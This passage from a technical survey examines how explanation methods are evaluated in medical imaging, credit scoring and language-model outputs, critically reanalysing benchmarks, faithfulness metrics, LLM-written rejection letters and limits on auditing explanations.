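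Elangovan and Ting argue that shifting maps are a problem even when the diagnoses remain accurate, because clinicians lose trust when a map moves to different anatomy for the same disease, and regulators expect trustworthy explanations. These are good reasons to measure stability, but they don't show that either map is wrong.

They partly accept the objection that explainers measure different things, so disagreement between explainers is normal and can be informative. They argue that this strengthens their case, because a score for one explainer can't support a claim about explanations in general.

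They want journals and conferences to require at least two explainers with different mathematical foundations. They also want manufacturers to name the explainer when applying for approval of a medical device, and to revalidate the device if they change the explainer. They imagine a hospital that approves InceptionV3 on the basis of LayerCAM and later switches to Grad-CAM++ to save computing time. The diagnoses would stay the same, so ordinary monitoring would not flag the switch, and radiologists would see explanations the hospital had never tested.

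Their experiment covers only two closely related explainers, which both use gradients at the same late layer. DenseNet201's similar scores with both therefore don't show that its explanations would be equally stable with LIME or SHAP. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.96 or higher between Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, but doesn't treat them as evidence of faithfulness or biological validity.

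### Thirteen explainers for head and neck cancer

Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*. They used CT and PET scans of 651 patients to train and test a network that predicts how soon a tumour will return. In 66% of patient pairs, the network gave the higher risk to the patient whose tumour returned earlier, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

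The researchers used 13 explainers to explain its predictions for 163 test patients, then ranked the explainers on 24 metrics: ten for faithfulness, five for stability under small changes to the input, three for complexity and six for plausibility. (The paper's discussion gives the total number of metrics as 20.) The table shows average ranks for seven of the explainers, where 1 is best and 13 is worst. The spread is the standard deviation of an explainer's ten faithfulness ranks.

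| Explainer | Faithfulness | Spread | Stability | Complexity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.7 | 4.1 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| LIME | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradient | 8.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

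Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but uses masked copies of the image instead of gradients. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

Ma and colleagues single out Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because both rank in the top three for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility. But both are in the bottom three for stability, with gradient × input between them. A hospital that cared most about stability would choose Expected Gradients, which ranks 12th of 13 for faithfulness.

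The faithfulness ranking is unreliable. If each metric ranked the explainers at random, the spread would be √((13² − 1)/12), or about 3.7. The actual spreads run from 3.5 to 5.0, so the ten metrics agree about as little as random rankings would. Averaging the ranks doesn't solve the problem. The 13 average ranks have a mean of 5.9 instead of the 7 expected for ranks 1 to 13, so some metrics must have produced ties. The top three explainers are 1.2 to 1.4 places better than the 5.9 mean, and an average of ten random ranks would typically be about 1.2 places away from it.

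The plausibility results have a different weakness. Ma and colleagues measured plausibility against doctors' outlines of the tumour, which they had also given to the network. The network's input was the average of the CT scan, the PET scan and the outlined volume, so every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) inside the outline was brighter by a third of the full range. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT ranked in the top three for plausibility. All three multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, which favours bright voxels. They may do much worse on a network that has to find the tumour without the outlines.

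### The LATEC benchmark

Ma and colleagues modelled their study on LATEC, a much larger benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. LATEC covers 17 explainers, 20 metrics and three kinds of data: images, 3D volumes and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. For each kind, it uses three datasets and three network designs. Not every explainer works with every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, dataset and network.

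Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same property ranked each explainer more consistently than random ranks would. On images, the metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients. For DeepLIFT, Score-CAM, gradient × input and occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn), they passed in only about 27% of cases. Some metrics may have failed because there were too few of them to show real agreement. But a researcher who reports only one or two metrics for such an explainer can easily make it look good or bad.

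Metrics can also mislead when they agree. The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, yet they rated Grad-CAM's compact blobs as more complex than scattered dots. All three ignore whether the highlighted pixels are neighbours. For example, 100 equally bright pixels in a single patch have an entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, while 20 scattered across the image have an entropy of ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Most readers would find the single patch easier to take in. The same metrics ranked Grad-CAM last in the cancer study.

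The benchmark also provides the best evidence that some rankings carry over. Rankings changed substantially between kinds of data, but within one kind they changed little between datasets or networks, except those of the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients and advise against the Grad-CAM family for 3D volumes.

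The cancer study also used 3D volumes and LATEC's own software for them, but Score-CAM ranked first for faithfulness and Expected Gradients second to last. A developer who relied on one study would therefore have avoided the explainer that the other ranked first. Still, the ten metrics agreed so little that this result doesn't refute LATEC's advice.

### Deleted patches in breast scans

When an ablation test deletes part of an image, the auditor must choose what to put in the gap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tests how much that choice matters, using a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model is a transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to control how much information each patch takes from the others.

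The researchers deleted patches in order of attribution, 5% at a time, and averaged the model's confidence over the whole sequence. If an explainer is faithful, confidence should fall early and the average should be low. As a control, they deleted patches in random order. They used four kinds of deletion:

- Black replacement sets a patch to 10 standard deviations below the average brightness.
- White replacement sets it to 10 standard deviations above the average.
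- Minimum replacement uses the darkest value in the same scan.
- Attention masking stops the network from using the patch at all, so nothing has to fill the gap.

The table gives the average confidence for random order and four of the explainers. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
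|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black replacement, no explainer did clearly better than random order. Every explainer's confidence interval overlapped with the interval for random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. Such dark patches don't occur in the test scans, and they probably disturb the model so much that their position hardly matters. The random average of 0.355 is close to one third, the confidence expected from a three-class model with no information.

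White patches are just as artificial, but they gave more useful results. All the explainers had lower averages than random order, and the intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were clearly separate from it. The gap between explainers and random order was even wider with the darkest real value or attention masking.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explainers depends strongly on the replacement. In their figures, the replacement changes the gaps between explainers more than their order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two in every column, and HiResCAM is always last of the four. But Grad-CAM's advantage over random order grows from 0.008 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. An auditor who used only black patches might reject every explainer, including the two that perform well in the other tests.

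They prefer attention masking because it introduces no false brightness values. But it works only with transformers, and a scan with missing patches may still be unlike anything the network saw in training.

Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes changed the ranking much more. Grad-CAM explains the score for a particular class, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class, so the researchers averaged its maps, using absolute gradients, to compare the methods on equal terms. Grad-CAM's average confidence under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention and not clearly better than random order. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from explaining a specific class, although the switch to absolute gradients may also have contributed to the rise.

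The model was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful explainer should describe a poor model as accurately as a good one, but they acknowledge that the ranking might differ for a stronger model.

### Metrics compared with clinical evidence

Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant scan in which all the class-specific explainers highlighted the lesion, although their faithfulness scores differed widely across the test set. Clinicians tend to look for this kind of match between the explanation and the disease. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) draws on a survey of radiologists and recommends measuring the overlap between an explanation and the areas that radiologists mark.

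Experts can't mark every scan, so a metric that a computer could calculate in their place would be valuable. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) presents a search for one. The researchers applied seven metrics to eight explainers, using two tasks and several network designs. The brain scans came from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, and ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. Earlier tests of metrics had used deliberately degraded explanations as the answer key. This one used three kinds of clinical evidence:

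- Voxel-based morphometry compares the amount of brain tissue at each point across many people.
- Regional associations relate the volumes of whole brain regions to the quantity of interest.
- Radiologists gave their own assessments.

Many of the widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence. The network's design also often affected their scores, so a high score could reflect the network instead of the explainer. Only the "Robustness score" did well throughout. It measures how little an explanation changes when the network is retrained from different random starting values. The researchers recommend it as a substitute for clinical validation on a large scale.

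Few earlier studies had looked at this kind of stability. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, found that 62 hadn't tested the robustness of their explanations, and lists only two that varied the starting values.

### What the network uses and what the disease changes

An explanation map that agrees with clinical evidence is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network uses the changes that the disease causes in the brain. If a network recognised Alzheimer's disease by differences between scanners, much as some X-ray models rely on chest drains, a faithful map would not match the anatomy. The hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so a program that highlighted it in every scan would match the anatomy well and have a perfect Robustness score without using the network.

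*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports saliency maps that depended on what the networks had learned but located tumours poorly. The maps changed when the researchers randomised the networks' deeper layers, with rank correlations of 0.19 or lower. But Integrated Gradients and LIME located tumours only 1.4 to 3.0 times as well as chance, and for three transformers, Grad-CAM put 33% to 42% of its attribution in the outer 10% of the image. Comparing the maps with the tumour's outline can't show whether the networks or the explainers caused the poor localisation.

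An outline can test faithfulness if the auditor first makes sure that the network uses only the outlined region. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, did this with about 45,000 UK Biobank scans. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after adjusting each measurement so that other regions carried no information about it. Removing the region from the scans reduced the networks' R² to nearly zero, so any attribution outside the region was an error of the explainer.

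On brain scans, Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the relevant region, and LRP highlighted large areas unrelated to the prediction. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On ImageNet photographs the order was reversed, with Grad-CAM and LRP scoring well and SmoothGrad worse. Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between brain scans and photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects. The reference regions used to score the maps may also have differed in quality. If the ImageNet regions were object outlines, as is common, a faithful map could score lower whenever the network used the background.

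They also explained a network that estimates age from brain scans, comparing multiple sclerosis patients with healthy people. According to LRP, the network relied more on the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, in patients, but according to SmoothGrad it relied on them less. One could find a medical explanation for either map, so a plausibility check would be a poor way to choose between them.

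### Why stable explanations might match anatomy

Random noise could explain much of the link between the Robustness score and clinical evidence. Suppose that an explainer's map after each training run is a common pattern with a variance of 1 plus independent noise with a variance of v. Let r be the correlation between the common pattern and the clinical evidence. Then

stability between runs = 1 / (1 + v)

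clinical agreement = r / √(1 + v)

| Noise v | Stability | Clinical agreement, r = 0.6 | Clinical agreement, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In each column, the more stable explainer agrees better with the clinical evidence, so the stability score is useful for picking the less noisy of several explainers. But stability is the same in both columns, so it can't show whether the common pattern is a disease or a shortcut the network learns in every run.

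A faithful explainer would also get a lower Robustness score if two training runs produced equally accurate networks that relied on different parts of the brain.

### Stability between stages and between runs

Elangovan and Ting's results don't necessarily rule out a stability score that works as a general measure of quality, because their study and the brain study varied different things. Elangovan and Ting compared one network with itself at two stages of training, and ranked networks. The brain study compared separate training runs, and judged metrics by how well their scores for explainers matched clinical evidence. A metric can be useful for comparing explainers even if no network has a single stability score that holds for all of them.

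The X-ray figures offer some support for this. LayerCAM had a higher overlap than Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, so the order of the explainers stayed the same while the order of the networks changed. But with only two explainers and three networks, the explainers would keep the same order by chance one time in four.

The studies' findings on network design are harder to reconcile. According to the brain study, its score separates the quality of the explainer from the design of the network. In the X-ray study, LayerCAM's overlap ranged from 0.519 to 0.777 depending on the network. That range might come from the second stage of training changing some networks more than others, or from lasting differences between the designs. Training each X-ray network several times from different starting values and comparing the finished versions would show which.

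## Credit decisions, equally accurate models and written reasons

In the chest X-ray study, changing the explainer changed the reasons given for a diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. Changing the model can have the same effect. This matters in lending, where companies usually have to give rejected applicants reasons. Some proposed systems also use a language model to write the reasons in sentences, and the language model may misstate them.

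Suppose the lender from the earlier example receives an application from someone with an income of 50, debt of 40 and 4 years in the job. The loan model gives a score of 50 + 25 − 32 + 8 = 51, below the 58 needed for approval. The lender had also considered a second model:

second score = 21 + 0.2 × income − 0.1 × debt + 6 × years

Both models give the average applicant 56 and this applicant 51, but their SHAP attributions differ.

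| Model | Income | Debt | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | −8 | −2 | 51 |
| Second | +2 | −1 | −6 | 51 |

The main reason for the rejection is debt under the first model and the short time in the job under the second. Each attribution is exactly right about its own model, so the disagreement doesn't mean either is unfaithful. But it does affect what the applicant should do. Cutting debt to 30 would raise the first score to 59, enough for approval, but the second only to 52. Two more years in the job would raise the second score to 63 but the first only to 55.

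### Five models on 24 datasets

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how common such disagreement is across 24 public datasets, including German Credit, a collection of 1,000 loan applications. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model, logistic regression.

The paper defines two models as equivalent if they make the same prediction for every record in a dataset. The experiment used a weaker condition, keeping only the test records to which all five models gave the same label, an average of 68.3%. The models could still differ in confidence, and they disagreed on many of the other records. Their accuracy also differed slightly, averaging 79.2% for logistic regression and about 82% for the tree-based models.

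On the records that remained, the feature rankings of two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree-based model and the linear one. Of all 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features was different.

A further experiment included neural networks and a second linear model.

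| Pair of models | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that a model's family determines its explanations. The table supports this for linear and tree-based models, but the explanations from two neural networks agreed barely more than those from a neural network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana accepts that this complicates the claim and suggests that neural networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions.

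The paper's central evidence is weaker than it looks. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost twice on the same data with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings, which the main study used, involve no random sampling. If this experiment also used them, it compared two identical models.

Thackshanaramana also used different explainers for different models, with TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. The two can treat absent features differently. When LIME explained all the models on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a linear model to everything it explains. Using a single explainer may also have contributed.

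There is still good reason to expect some gap. Suppose that debt makes default more likely only for people on low incomes. A tree-based model can learn this interaction, and its attribution for debt will then depend on both debt and income, whereas a linear model's depends on debt alone. Thackshanaramana argues mathematically that more data won't close a gap of this kind. The two models will also give many applicants different scores, even where they make the same decision.

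### A reliability score for each applicant

To show which explanations depend on the choice of model, Thackshanaramana proposes a score for each individual case:

R(x) = average rank correlation between the explanations of x, over all pairs of models

The lender can report the explanation with confidence when the score is above 0.7 and should call it tentative when the score is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, the lender shouldn't present any one explanation as definitive. Thackshanaramana tested the score by computing it from four models and then checking the fifth. The fifth model's explanation agreed in 89.2% of cases where the score was above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases where it was below 0.5.

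These figures come from the same datasets that Thackshanaramana used to set the thresholds, and the paper describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees. The result also depends on which models the lender includes. Six linear models in the study had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, so a lender who compared only linear models would often get a score above 0.7. But the two loan models are both linear, and they rank the three features by the size of their attributions in opposite orders, which gives a correlation of −1. Ranking by signed value instead gives 0.5.

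Another difficulty appears in the paper's worked example, which concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. For a defendant whom all the models rated high-risk, XGBoost gives most weight to prior convictions (0.38) and logistic regression to age (0.42). The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations, but the printed weights give about 0.66 if a feature missing from one list counts as zero. At 0.66, the explanations don't disagree substantially by the paper's standard, yet the main reason given to the defendant would depend on the model. A lender who reports only the main reason should therefore also check how often the top feature changes between models.

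### Using explanations to choose a model

A low reliability score is a warning about the choice of model, not a sign that the explanation is faulty. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should differ when models reach similar predictions in different ways. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) A developer could then use the explanations to choose among the models, for example by rejecting one that relies on gender.

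This works only if the explanations are right. Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which checks whether the features an explanation names are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for a record.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those neighbours to predict its output for the original record.

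The score is the share of records for which the prediction is right. AXE never alters a record, so a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can't affect the result.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used the attack on LIME and SHAP described earlier, in which a model discriminates on real records but responds to a harmless decoy feature on artificial ones. They built ten such models on three datasets and wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy. For the German Credit model designed to fool LIME, AXE scored the correct explanation, gender, at 1.000 and the decoy at 0.680. For the one designed to fool SHAP, the scores were 0.990 and 0.690. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models, compared with seven for a test that altered the most important features and three for a test that altered the least important ones.

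The task suited AXE because each model made its decisions from a single feature. With real models, the method can confuse a feature that predicts the output with one that the model uses. If a lender's model relied on postcode, and postcode matched ethnicity exactly in the data, AXE would give full marks to an explanation that named either one. It also can't distinguish between models that make identical predictions on the dataset, because it uses no other information about them. To tell the two loan models apart, AXE would need records of applicants they treat differently, such as someone with an income of 50, debt of 30 and 4 years in the job.

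### Three conditions for a written reason

Suppose the lender keeps the first model and uses a language model to turn that model's attribution into a letter. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system and audited the text it produced. Their credit model combines four boosted-tree models with a neural network and has an AUC of 0.954 on a public dataset of 32,581 applications. They averaged SHAP and LIME attributions and passed the four largest, with their signs, to Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt also contained the applicant's details and lists of features that matter to the credit model in general.

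They set three conditions for the text:

- *Membership.* Every feature the text names must be in the list of drivers supplied.
- *Direction.* If the text presents a feature as raising or lowering the risk, the sign of the attribution must match.
- *Coverage.* The text must name the driver with the largest attribution.

They audited the loan application of a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model predicted a 94% probability of default. A positive attribution in the table means the feature raised that probability.

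| Feature | Attribution | Phi-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | doesn't mention it |
| Home ownership | positive | raises risk (correct) |
| Business venture | −0.072 | raises risk (wrong) |
| Income | −0.057 | raises risk (wrong) |
| Age | −0.009 | raises risk (wrong) |

The text reads smoothly and gets the level of risk right, but it reverses three of the four directions it states. It also omits the one obvious problem, a loan as large as the applicant's yearly income. Pratama and Tseng add that age was not among the four drivers supplied, which would break the membership condition. But elsewhere they write that the text reversed three of the four drivers it was given, and those three include age.

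They suggest that Phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the evidence. That could explain the error about the venture, which sounds risky, but not the one about income, since a belief that high income is good would have led to the right answer. They also note that the sign of the income attribution varies widely between applicants. But the instructions gave the sign for this applicant, so that variation can't explain why the text contradicted it. Phi-2 may have been told that the risk was high and presented the available features as reasons for it.

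### Passing all three conditions with the wrong reason

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a text to be a reliable account of the attributions supplied. For the rejected applicant in the loan example, the attributions are +5 for income, −8 for debt and −2 for years. Suppose the rejection letter says, "We rejected your application mainly because you have been in your job for only four years. Your debt also counted slightly against you." The letter meets all three conditions, because both features are in the list, both directions are right, and it mentions debt, the top driver. But it gives years in the job as the main reason, when debt counted more against the applicant.

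The conditions also test the text only against the attributions, which may be incomplete or wrong. Pratama and Tseng's system gave Phi-2 only the top four drivers, which on average accounted for 72.3% of an applicant's total attribution. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking, and averaging rankings that differ this much doesn't produce a consensus.

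Even a correct attribution can leave out something the applicant would want to know. A previous default ranked 16th of 17 features in the credit model because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on the attributions would mention the grade but omit the default that lowered it.

### Error rates for newer language models

Pratama and Tseng documented a single case and didn't estimate how often such failures occur. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report error rates for five other language models in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They sampled 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, gave the language models the top three SHAP features for each person, and compared the resulting texts with the attributions. The table shows the results for German Credit.

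| Language model | Correct feature values | Correct direction | Correct rank | Top three mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% | 94.7% |

The larger models were much better at stating directions, but even 98% accuracy per feature leaves errors in a noticeable share of letters. If errors were independent, a letter about three features would have every direction right 94% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22% with GPT-4o mini. Even the best models had trouble with rank, which Pratama and Tseng's conditions don't test.

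Across the four datasets, 86% of the errors in direction presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision, as Phi-2 had done with income. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most frequent kind of error a "plausible falsehood". In German Credit, for instance, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, although it sounds like a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini never described that feature or two similar ones correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

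Such errors can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini named the checking account as the most important feature whatever the attributions were. It was the top feature for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model identified the top feature correctly for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. An auditor who reported only the average accuracy would miss this gap. The two most accurate models showed no significant gap between groups.

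### Stricter checks on the text

Pratama and Tseng describe their three checks as automatic and requiring almost no extra computation, because the attributions are already in memory. But a program also has to identify what the text claims. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model for this, and when they checked 100 of its readings by hand, 94 were entirely correct. If the model that writes the text is very accurate, some of the errors that such a check reports will therefore be mistakes by the model that reads it.

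*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that checks the rank, direction and value of each feature and sends any errors back to the language model for rewriting. This check would catch the letter that put years ahead of debt. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) adds a test that the baseline, the contributions in the text and any remainder add up to the stated estimate, and that every number can be traced to the attribution. In the loan example, a letter would have to start from the average score of 56, add 5 for income, subtract 8 for debt and 2 for years, and arrive at 51.

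Another approach applies the idea of the parameter test to text. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, compares 30 explanations that a language model wrote for the trained model with explanations for a version with random parameters. The two sets had little in common, so the language model wasn't just repeating general chemistry. The paper calls the text strictly faithful, but the test doesn't show that, because a language model that reversed every sign would also produce different text for the two models.

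### Models edited to have a known reason

Language models can also explain their own answers. An auditor then has no attribution to compare with the text and must rely on a faithfulness metric. To find out which metrics work, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extends the diagnosticity measure of Chan and colleagues. They had used random numbers as the unfaithful explanations, but this method doesn't carry over to text because random words don't form an explanation.

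Zaman and Srivastava instead edit what a language model treats as fact. In one copy of the model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both copies answer no to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They call their measure causal diagnosticity:

causal diagnosticity = average over pairs of (1 if the metric prefers the faithful explanation, 0.5 for a tie, 0 otherwise)

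A metric that assigned random scores would get about 0.5. The rule for ties matters because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same result.

They applied this to several kinds of metrics on fact-checking, analogy, counting and multi-step reasoning tasks. One metric tests whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. Another compares the words in the question that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. Four others damage the model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and measure the effect on the answer. The best metric varied by task and model, but Zaman and Srivastava found that Filler Tokens, which replaces the reasoning with dots, did best overall. Metrics with a continuous score generally did better than yes-or-no ones, but could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

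The success of Filler Tokens is less informative than it seems. Its score is the model's confidence in its answer with the explanation, minus its confidence with the dots. Suppose the confidence is 95% with the faithful explanation, 80% with the unfaithful one and 60% with dots. The scores are 0.35 and 0.20, and because both subtract the same 60%, it doesn't affect their order. On these pairs, the metric mainly favours the explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer. The main editing method states the new fact in the model's instructions, so an explanation that repeats the fact could increase the model's confidence without showing how the model reached its answer.

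The test also depends on the edits working. If a copy still treats Rihanna as a singer, neither explanation is faithful to it. Most of the explanations in the benchmark are synthetic texts written to fit the edits, and they state the difference between the two copies more clearly than a model's own explanation might.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) proposes a metric that avoids damaged text. The metric uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal signals with those from another run, to test whether the model's answer and explanation have the same causes. Among the models tested, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give more faithful explanations.

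Newer results haven't settled which metric to trust. A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary between tasks and models. A later paper by Zaman and Srivastava, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also covers reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It examines a popular metric that adds a hint to the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer. Many of the explanations that failed this test were faithful according to other metrics, including more than half in some models.

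Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction does little to help a rejected loan applicant, who won't know what to change if the letter omits the main reason, even if everything in it is true.

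## What an outside auditor can verify

Most of the audits described so far required the model itself, or at least the ability to run it on chosen inputs, and they assumed that its owner was honest. A rejected loan applicant has only the decision and the explanation that came with it. The lender benefits from giving reasons that are hard to contest, and a model owner can deliberately cause an explainer to produce misleading explanations.

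An outside auditor can't verify one explanation in isolation, because the stated reason might be true of a different model that would have made the same decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the lender to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They prove that one explanation from a remote service can't rule out such a lie, and they find that a user who compares several explanations is unlikely to catch a contradiction in practice. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much a regulator or a large group of users could learn by pooling decisions and explanations.

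### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

In this framework, the auditor receives a random sample of n cases, with the model's yes-or-no decision and an explanation for each. The auditor can't query the model about other cases. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions throughout that region. The clearest example is an anchor, which gives ranges of feature values within which the model nearly always makes the same decision.

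The lender might tell the rejected applicant with an income of 50, debt of 40 and 4 years in the job that it rejects people with an income of at most 60, debt of at least 35 and at most 5 years in the job. But some people in the region this rule covers do get loans. For example, someone with an income of 60, debt of 35 and 5 years in the job scores 62 and is approved. If the auditor's sample contains 200 other applicants in the region and the lender approved 10 of them, the rule is wrong for about 5% of the region.

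local loss = share of the cases in the region for which the rule and the model disagree

An explanation counts as wrong if its local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor sets, such as 10%. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that are wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this share over the average loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

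An explanation's local mass is the share of the data that falls inside its region, and the explainer's locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any of its explanations. It is easier for an explanation to be correct when its region is small, though one that covered only a single applicant would explain nothing. If the lender narrows its rule to incomes of at most 50, debt of at least 40 and at most 4 years in the job, the highest possible score is 51, so the rule is always correct. But the narrower rule covers fewer applicants, so the auditor has fewer decisions to check it against.

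SHAP doesn't fit this framework because its attributions include neither a region nor a rule. LIME and gradient methods fit only if their output is interpreted as a linear rule near the input. They don't specify how far that rule extends, so an auditor would need that information from the lender.

### How many cases the auditor needs

The bounds use three more symbols. The auditor accepts a relative error of ε₁ in the threshold γ and an error of ε₂ in the estimated share of wrong explanations, and δ is the permitted probability that the audit fails. Let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. The lower bound, with the constants from the proof, is

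n = 1 / (2592 × ε × λ^(1 − 8ε))

For any method of auditing, there are a model and an explainer with locality λ for which a sample of this size or smaller gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. The upper bound is the number of cases with which one particular method always succeeds with probability 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it grows in proportion to

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

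The table uses the full formulas with γ = 0.1, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Locality λ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 18 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 12,800 | 180 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | 884,000 | 18 quadrillion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 61 million | 1.8 quintillion |

Each time the smallest region shrinks by a factor of ten, the lower bound grows about eightfold and the upper bound tenfold. These growth rates are close, but the bounds themselves differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. A large lender could easily supply the 1,500 cases at the lower bound, but no lender could supply the 18 trillion at the upper bound.

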